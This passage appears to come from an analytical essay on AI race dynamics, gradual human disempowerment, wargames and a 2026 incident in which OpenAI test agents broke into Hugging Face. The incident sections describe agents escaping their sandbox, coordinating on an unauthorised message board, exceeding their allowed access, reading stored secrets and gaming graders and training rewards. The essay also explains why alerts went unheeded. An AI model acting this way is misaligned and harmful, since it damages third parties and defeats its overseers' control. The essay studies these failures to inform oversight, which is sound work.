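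Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis largely determines whether technology seems to follow a fixed path. A historian who studies one company over five years will find arguments, accidents and strong personalities. Someone who studies many countries over a century may find that they all ended up with much the same technology. Both can be right, just as any one wrongful disconnection can be avoidable even when some failure that year is nearly certain.

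This kind of selection can be slow. If suppliers that delegate start with a tenth of the market and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the others grow by 2 per cent, the delegating suppliers take about 76 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 22 per cent instead, they take about 12 years. Neither case requires any cautious supplier to start delegating, although many would copy their rivals, which would shorten these times.

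Accidents can also cancel the advantage. Suppose serious agent failures put 3 in every 100 delegating suppliers out of business each year. A group that would have grown by 5 per cent now grows by slightly less than 2 per cent, and the cautious suppliers gain ground. This happens only if suppliers pay for their own failures. If the losses fall on the families who wrongly lose power, the delegating suppliers keep their advantage. Legislatures and courts decide who pays, so competition limits a company's choices much more than those of the society that writes the rules.

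Countries have no legislature above them, so this remedy works less well for armies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that removing AI from a military would endanger the country, and that governments would therefore have to rely on automated defences. In their view, people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" rather than a coup.

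### When delegation becomes hard to reverse

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how dependence on AI grows. AI systems first handle emails and administrative tasks, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of work, competitors need more of it just to keep up. Eventually people's livelihoods depend on processes that nobody can stop without enormous harm, and too few people still have the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which a country can't simply switch off.

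The comparison also shows a gap in the argument, because people can't do without the grid but still regulate it, set its prices and replace its power stations one at a time. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can have meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every part, provided they can still change the arrangements. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they will keep or regain it. An electricity supplier that leaves everything to an agent for a weekend has almost no influence over the agent until Monday, but will almost certainly regain that influence. A society, by contrast, could have plenty of influence today and a high chance of losing it for good.

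Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure such changes using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, their report for RAND, an American research organisation, examines decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members agree, the whole group has to choose what they want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The report tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

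Suppose the supplier's risk committee has five people and decides by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition. If the company also gives four AI systems a vote, a majority is five out of nine, so the people can still decide by themselves, but only if all five agree. With five AI systems, a majority is six out of ten, and neither group can decide by itself. With six AI systems, a majority is six out of eleven, and the AI systems can decide without any human votes.

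An AI system can control a committee without a formal vote, which few companies are likely to give it. This happens if, for example, three of the committee's five members always approve whatever the system recommends.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence. An institution can remove them from a decision, give AI systems decision-making power alongside them, or let AI choose which options they see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the third, agenda control, the most subtle. People don't know which options an AI system has left out, so they can't object to the omission.

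An AI system can sometimes control the result without hiding anything. Suppose that three directors have to choose between pausing the disconnection agent, adding a two-day wait and changing nothing. They rank the options like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Wait | No change |
| B | Wait | No change | Pause |
| C | No change | Pause | Wait |

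Two of the three directors prefer pausing to waiting, two prefer waiting to no change, and two prefer no change to pausing. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the directors first vote between pausing and waiting, pausing wins but then loses to no change, so the agent carries on as before. An AI system that prepares the agenda could produce this result without casting a vote.

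In the model, the erosion ends in a state where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator fits that description, and so does a committee that must agree unanimously. The size and number of coalitions therefore can't show on their own that AI has displaced people, and who belongs to them matters most. The model also doesn't predict that real institutions will reach this state, because the mathematics doesn't determine how fast they move towards it or whether they turn back.

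Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to turn back. AI systems that held the power would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. The first reason applies only if AI systems would resist, but the other two could apply even to systems that obey every instruction.

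Acemoglu et al. (2026) model one way skills could disappear. When people work something out for themselves, they also add to what everyone knows. Accurate advice from an AI agent improves their decisions today but gives them less reason to learn. If the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually vanishes in the model even though each person still gets good advice. So beyond some point, more accurate AI can leave people worse off. In the model, better ways of pooling human knowledge make this collapse less likely.

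This model shows how a tipping point could arise without bad intentions or faulty software, though it is a model of knowledge and doesn't imply that people lose political power. It also points to a more specific remedy than "keep people involved", since an employee who approves an agent's decisions all day learns very little.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the people in these scenarios are implausibly passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests and political conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later. In 2023, Hollywood writers used a strike to demand rules on AI. AI often threatens skilled professionals, who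 may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

Jedlička also points out that a prediction can change what people do. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers withdraw their money. A warning that people are about to lose control of AI could instead provoke them into preventing it. The scenarios mostly leave out reactions like that of the head of Anthropic, who in September 2026 called for the industry to slow down, though his call may change nothing.

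Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that resistance works because institutions need the people who resist. Studios had to negotiate with writers because they couldn't make films without them. If AI could write the films, a strike would do the studios little harm. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but assume that security forces using AI would contain it. Some people would also defend the new arrangements. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the industry. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

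His criticism therefore casts more doubt on the claim that the change will be smooth than on the claim about where it will end. But if people lose bargaining power gradually, they have the most at the start. Laws and contracts that people win while employers and governments still need them could outlast that need, as Norway's democracy outlasted its government's dependence on ordinary taxes.

He also doubts that AI would affect every country in the same way, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. The standard reply is that countries that held back would lose out to their rivals. How much they would lose depends on the gap in growth rates. If a country's economy grows by 2 per cent a year while a rival's grows by 3 per cent, after 30 years it will be about a quarter smaller than if it had kept up, which is a serious loss but a survivable one.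 If the rival's grows by 12 per cent, it will be about 94 per cent smaller, and the country may no longer be able to defend itself. Anyone who thinks competition makes the loss of control inevitable therefore has to believe that keeping people in charge would be very expensive.

### Slow adoption and declined technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, however capable the software is. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to reorganise buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

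Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but they may not use it to fix them. The electricity suppliers that delegate still take over the market, though it takes 76 years. Gradual change may even be harder to resist because, as Boudreaux warns, there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control. Adoption is also uneven. Frontier developers tend to be the first users of their own systems, so an estimate based on hospitals or factories could be badly wrong for the companies where a loss of control might matter most.

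Still, the extra time is useful if someone is responsible for looking for drift and can act on it, as in the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The officials running Robodebt also had time, four years of it, but they didn't act on their lawyers' warnings.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace objects to the assumption that people always adopt a technology that offers an advantage. Her examples of technologies that societies have restricted or largely left alone include human cloning, genetic modification of people and nuclear energy. Genetic modification is a particularly good example because it might make a country more competitive, yet countries have mostly avoided it without a formal treaty.

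These precedents are weaker than they look. Genetically modifying children would take decades to produce benefits, and the idea disgusts many people. A company that delegates its invoices to an AI agent, by contrast, saves money this year and upsets hardly anyone. Some countries gave up nuclear energy while others kept building reactors. Restraint has been least reliable where an advantage might decide a war. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them.

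But institutions can use AI widely and still refuse to hand over particular decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can identify a decision they both want people to make, even where military competition is most intense. It isn't strong evidence that restraint will last, because neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping its word.

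*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that giving decision-making power to AI isn't inevitable, because it would result from collective human decisions, but acknowledges that the risk may be too small for any single party to worry about. Any one company's restraint would change almost nothing, but a rule that binds all of them could change a great deal. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by halting trading for everyone when prices fall far enough, so stopping puts no firm at a disadvantage.

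### Testing the argument on the evidence so far

There is good evidence that institutions delegate when AI is useful. Frontier developers already use it to automate their own research, and Bollinger and colleagues describe operators who transferred authority to agents without meaning to. Their study, based partly on 14 interviews, can't show how common this is, but it fits the claim that people can lose control of decisions without anyone choosing that outcome.

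The amount of work AI does is a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Even if agents write most of a company's software, engineers may still decide what to build, reject bad work and restore an earlier version. A single agent that can cut off a household's electricity may matter more than a thousand that draft code for review. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, even an accurate count of delegated work would measure people's influence today rather than the chance that they will lose it permanently.

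RAND suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide an AI system's authority is. A falling override rate can mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that people are missing more of them. Suppose the supplier's staff reject 5 in every 100 disconnections one year and 1 in 100 the next. If the agent's mistakes fell from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, the staff are still catching them. If it still makes 5 mistakes in every 100, they are missing at least four out of five. The supplier could find out which is happening by adding known errors to the batch and counting how many the staff catch.

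Evidence about who can reverse delegation is more encouraging for now, though it comes from only a few cases. Developers can still withdraw models that run on their own servers, and England could quickly drop its exam-grading algorithm because it still had teachers' estimates to use instead. But withdrawing a model becomes harder as customers come to depend on it, and England would have had no estimates to use if schools had stopped making them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise and procedures needed to restore human decision-making, and test whether they could do it. They also want minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure and the military.

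The claim that institutions respond less to people once they need them less has hardly been tested, because employers and governments almost everywhere still depend on human work. Until that changes, the argument rests on comparisons such as the one with oil, and a confident prediction of permanent disempowerment goes well beyond the evidence.

The argument would be weaker if companies that give named people a tested veto over their AI agents kept their market share for a decade against rivals that don't. It would also be weaker if institutions routinely took decisions back from AI before a disaster forced them to, or if governments that came to rely less on taxing wages still responded to voters as much as before. Each of these would need a fair sample, because a company that takes a decision back from an agent is unlikely to announce it, and one that went bankrupt because it moved too slowly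 will blame many other things.

If competition pushes people out of decisions, reversals should become rarer and more expensive over time, even at institutions that want to reverse course. The supplier could test this by switching off its agents for one day every year and having staff do the work. If ten employees can manage in the first year, but three years later the company needs outside contractors and a month to prepare, it has lost much of its ability to take the decisions back, even if the head of collections still has the authority to stop the agent.

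## Race models and wargames: running the AI race many times

Researchers can test whether competition forces people to give up control of AI by writing down rules for a race and running it many times, with equations or human players. If nearly every run ends badly, even with different players and luck, the rules are enough to explain the result. If some runs end well, comparing them with the others may show whether someone's choice or just chance made the difference.

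However, when runs end the same way, that shows only what follows from the rules. Every game of musical chairs leaves somebody standing because the organiser removes a chair. Researchers therefore also have to vary the rules and ask whether real companies and governments could change theirs.

### Why careful teams lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

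A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1, so when *µ* is large, skill usually decides the race.

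Suppose there are two hostile teams (*e* = 1), *µ* is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56 per cent and its expected payoff rises slightly, to 0.9 × 0.564, or about 0.51. The other team has the same reason to cut corners, so both keep lowering their safety until a further cut would no longer raise their expected payoff.

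To find that point, suppose every team has safety *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* on average, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains the team *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The gain equals the cost when

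*εse*/*µ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. In the example, both teams settle at 0.75. One race in four ends in disaster, and each team can expect only 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had stayed safe.

In this model, if the two teams ran the race 100 times, they would cut corners every time but cause about 25 disasters. If *µ* were 2 instead of 1.5, both teams would choose complete safety every time. The teams race because each can get ahead by taking risks and cares enough about who wins to do it.

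### More rivals, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose it leads a hostile rival, with an enmity *e* of 1, by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer a small chance of success to none. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without losing the race. In general, the maximum is its lead divided by *e*, so if the enmity were 0.5, the maximum would be 0.6.

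The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Adding three teams to the first race makes it much more dangerous, and halving the enmity makes it safer. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to gamble. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

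More surprisingly, information can increase risk-taking. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. The model covers only knowledge of capability, so this result doesn't settle whether AI companies should have to disclose more. The model has no regulator who could see a team's safety level and block the release of its AI. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, and there are no customers who might avoid a careless company. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams, or agreeing on more safety than each team would choose alone.

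### When winning alone isn't the best outcome

In the first example, everyone is worse off when the teams race, but a team that stays safe while its rival cuts corners does even worse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to present the case for racing between countries, then rejects that case, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

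*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race to build it usually assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that countries act rationally to protect their survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing a mistake.

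If AI is about to let one country dominate its rivals, the rivals have a reason to attack its data centres first. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to give one country a decisive lead, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Countries in the race should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

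Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs like these for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

Racing is now the better choice only if the rival is very likely to race. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. A country could therefore keep to an agreement even if it thought its rival would probably cheat, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on compliance wouldn't need to be close to perfect.

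The threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were less than 2, racing would always be better and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders believe that winning alone would be worse for them than nobody building superintelligence. Leaders who are confident that they can control it and avoid provoking an attack may not believe this.

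Even if they do, the model doesn't predict restraint, because both countries racing is also a stable outcome. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think these outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5 per cent, they should hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side races because it fears the other, so better information about what the other is doing can end the race.

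Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because a superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centres that other countries could see. They admit that inspections would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far fewer chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats to change the payoffs. They expect countries to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being ready to sabotage any project that gets close to it, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For example, if mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and racing alone is worth 4, each is tempted to race. A 50 per cent chance that sabotage will cut the racing country's payoff to 1 lowers the average value of racing alone to 2.5, so restraint becomes stable. But this works only if rivals notice the project in time and both sides can keep sabotage from escalating.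 Katzke and Futerman consider such attacks one of the main dangers of racing.

### A race with many rounds

In real races, companies can see what their rivals have done and respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies this with an evolutionary model and an experiment with human participants. Two players choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a player forward one step, and Unsafe development moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

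Unsafe development also earns more points in each round. A Safe player gets 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player gets 2.4 and 2 respectively. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reused the game, gives the prize for finishing ahead as 100 points, split between tied players. But winners and tied players may have a setback and lose everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

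The size of the prize makes Unsafe very tempting even at the highest risk. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points, because a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. If the players instead shared the prize in proportion to their progress, a single Unsafe round would lower the expected payoff from 59 to about 56. At this level of risk, the incentive to race therefore depends on a tiny lead winning the entire prize.

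In the evolutionary model, players tend to copy strategies that have earned more, and sometimes switch at random. There are four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move but begin with either Safe or Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy. At 60 per cent, the most common strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it is to start Safe and then copy. So making careless players bear more of the risk can produce cautious behaviour even when the competition and the prize stay the same. These shifts are clearest when players reliably copy the most successful strategies. In the version that best fitted the human data, players did so much less reliably and switched at random more often, which produced a more mixed population.

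The experiment, with 338 people in the main analysis, did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, or if they had chosen it themselves at the start of the race.

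The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competition, but every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that less competition would make people more careful.

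Pham and colleagues replaced the people with AI language models, in races of two to five players. This makes it easy to run a race many times, but the results depended on which of the seven models played. Some models that could recite the rules lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, and changing the format of the answers could change their choices. Adding players didn't steadily increase Unsafe play, whereas it does in most versions of the Armstrong model. Pham and colleagues present this work as exploratory, and repeating a race with copies of a model that makes these errors would add little to what the first race showed.

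### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Wargames use simpler mathematics than race models and give players more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years, in which every team can take two policy actions that it invents and choose which AI research to fund. Teams act simultaneously and can keep their decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

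*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

The published accounts of the games describe patterns but don't say how many games ended in disaster, so they don't provide a failure rate. When the teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always followed, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In quite a few games, a government that was falling behind attacked the leader, and a few games involved nuclear weapons. These attacks are a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because the prospect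 of them evidently hadn't deterred the leader.

The games also cast some doubt on the idea that countries in a trust dilemma would have no reason to cheat. In only a few games did the parties agree to slow down or to jointly develop the most advanced AI. When the facilitator privately asked them whether they would comply, at least one usually chose to defect.

No team delayed its final deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If all 43 games had reached that point and each had a 7 per cent chance of a delay, the chance of seeing no delays would be only about 4 per cent. So a last-minute delay is probably rare under these rules, whoever is playing.

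Earlier decisions mattered more. Games tended to go better when governments coordinated, or when players paused development before reaching human-level AI and used the time to check that it was safe. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the ending typically still required a roll of the dice. An inevitability curve for these games would probably rise steeply towards the end, as it did for Robodebt once the refunds had grown large. These results are only suggestive, because players who agreed to pause may have been more cooperative from the start, which may explain part of the improvement attributed to the pause.

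### How much of the race is in the rules?

Some of these patterns come from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it is less informative that governments usually fell behind. Several teams also often deploy advanced AI on the last turn. Each system has its own safety roll, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, all three systems in a game with three would be safe only 34 per cent of the time, however well the players had acted until then.

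Players also know that they won't have to live in the world they create, and after an afternoon developing an advanced AI, they may want to see what happens when they switch it on. On the other hand, many players already cared about AI risk, and all five games at conferences took place at effective altruism events, where such concern is common. Real executives might be less cautious. The mostly Western players also portrayed China as more consistent about safety than the United States, which is better evidence of what they expect from China than of how its leaders would act.

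The 43 games aren't 43 independent tests either. Three people who had helped design the game ran them and wrote up the results with a colleague. The three regularly exchanged lessons, and they completed the standard record for only 17 games. The race models also aren't fully separate from the wargames. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published the Armstrong model and later hosted the workshops that designed Intelligence Rising. Anders Sandberg, whom Armstrong and colleagues thank for helpful discussions, helped design the game. Katzke and Futerman cite the game's results as evidence that countries losing a race would attack.

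Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and would like other teams to develop their own games. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to one of two versions of the rules. In one, the game would stop soon after the first deployment, as it usually does now. In the other, it would continue for an unknown number of turns, so players would have to deal with whatever they had released. If teams in the second version delayed deployment, that would mean players now refuse to wait more because of how the game ends than because of competition.

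## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, decision by decision

In July 2026, OpenAI interrupted a test in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. It made repairs and restarted the test, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. This was close to the fresh start that players in a wargame can have after a disaster, so the incident gives unusually direct evidence about what an earlier stop would have achieved.

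The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to see the most its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, used that service to reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face through exposed login details and weaknesses in its servers.

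*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI research organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at another, Redwood Research. They estimate that 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the software they thought would mark their work. They hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how the marking worked.

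IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers and said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of this kind. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that repairing the damage took Hugging Face's security team two weeks. On Stix and colleagues' scale, that would be a deviation, the mildest category.

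### Late May: an internal team notices

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the software service asking other agents for it. Others found notes like this and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from this message board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

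OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether the team told anyone. The people in charge of the training run could presumably have paused it. They could also have removed the shared login that let the agents write to the service, as OpenAI did almost six weeks later.

A pause in May could have changed the model as well as the run. The agents that set up a new message board in July had been in training while the first one existed, so closing the first one earlier would have given them less practice. But it might not have stopped them from improvising ways to communicate, which OpenAI thinks agents began doing because it had trained them to work together through an approved tool. A pause would probably have made a breach less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

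The warning was also less obvious than it looks now, because the team had seen only one agent using the board. On 26 May, in an unrelated research run, other agents used strangers' login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. That would have been a much more alarming sign, but OpenAI doesn't say when it learned of it.

### 27 June: the advice not to stop

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the software service. The next day a security tool detected them scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

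These people had most of the information that mattered. It is less clear whether they had the authority to act on it, because OpenAI describes their decision as advice and doesn't say who received it. The company has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending such activity, which suggests people weren't sure in June who could do so.

The advice has a reasonable defence, because agents in a hacking test try to hack things and can be expected to set off alarms. According to Infobae, California alleges that OpenAI thought the activity was part of the test. Stopping a test at every alarm would interrupt a lot of harmless work. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

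But ExploitGym gives each agent a specific target to attack, and the research network wasn't one of those targets. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. The responders knew at the time that agents had violated both limits.

Stopping the run that day and removing the agents' access would have ended their control of the service eight days earlier. Nobody could have known that the agents would go on to attack Hugging Face, but people can tell that a test has gone beyond its limits without predicting a particular disaster.

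### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

The agents used the software service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that the agents had created an account and installed their own programs. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' login details and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The leaders of the response now knew that agents had taken over an important internal service, and they could have kept the tests off. But according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. Responders in their own company had identified the board eight days earlier, on 27 June. Similarly, the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who could have stopped it.

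The missing information mattered because, if large numbers of agents are sharing what they learn, somebody has to repair the software flaw and also ask what the agents will try next. A handover note from the June responders might have been enough to raise that question.

The leaders also had a better remedy, which OpenAI used on 20 July after discovering the break-in. It initially denied the agents' programs all outside network access, required stronger isolation, and cut them off from the software service, which it later removed altogether. OpenAI could have done this two weeks earlier. That would have disrupted other research that relied on the service, but OpenAI accepted that disruption once it knew about Hugging Face.

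The restart was the most avoidable of the decisions because the tests had already stopped and the leaders knew about a serious compromise and had an effective remedy available. By contrast, the staff on call in June would have had to interrupt a working test over an alert they had some reason to expect.

### 11 to 20 July: the break-in and its discovery

The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins. The next afternoon they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several parts of its computing infrastructure.

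Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the break-in. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI staff could still have stopped the tests, but they didn't know they had a reason to. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of the coding agents its staff used, but had paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because its engineers now know what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the one on 27 June hadn't led anyone to stop the run.

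On 19 July a security tool raised another alarm, this time about activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took over more of the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys for other systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attackers had taken those credentials.

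By then, more than a week had passed since the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but six days later it found another version still in use. So even after the company had decided to stop using the models, it didn't know everything it was running.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, somebody would have had to make a case for stopping.

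The rule may have been tested early, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got out of its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI missed its own target within a month of announcing it, though two hours is still far better than the eight days between the June alert and the July shutdown.

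### Would a stop in June have prevented the breach?

OpenAI's interruption in July suggests that a short stop in June would have achieved little. After the repairs, the agents' first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but less than two days after the repaired service came online, they succeeded by exploiting something the engineers hadn't fixed. If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June, made the same repairs and restarted two days later, much the same thing would probably have happened, and the breach might even have come sooner.

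Fixing one flaw or withdrawing one model wouldn't have been enough to stop the agents, because they also had backup routes. In May some had reached the internet through a separate tool that OpenAI provided for viewing web pages. On 19 July agents running on a different research model regained control of the software service using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Training had made this behaviour worse by sometimes rewarding it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. Most of the cheating was less dramatic, such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the loopholes it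 has noticed.

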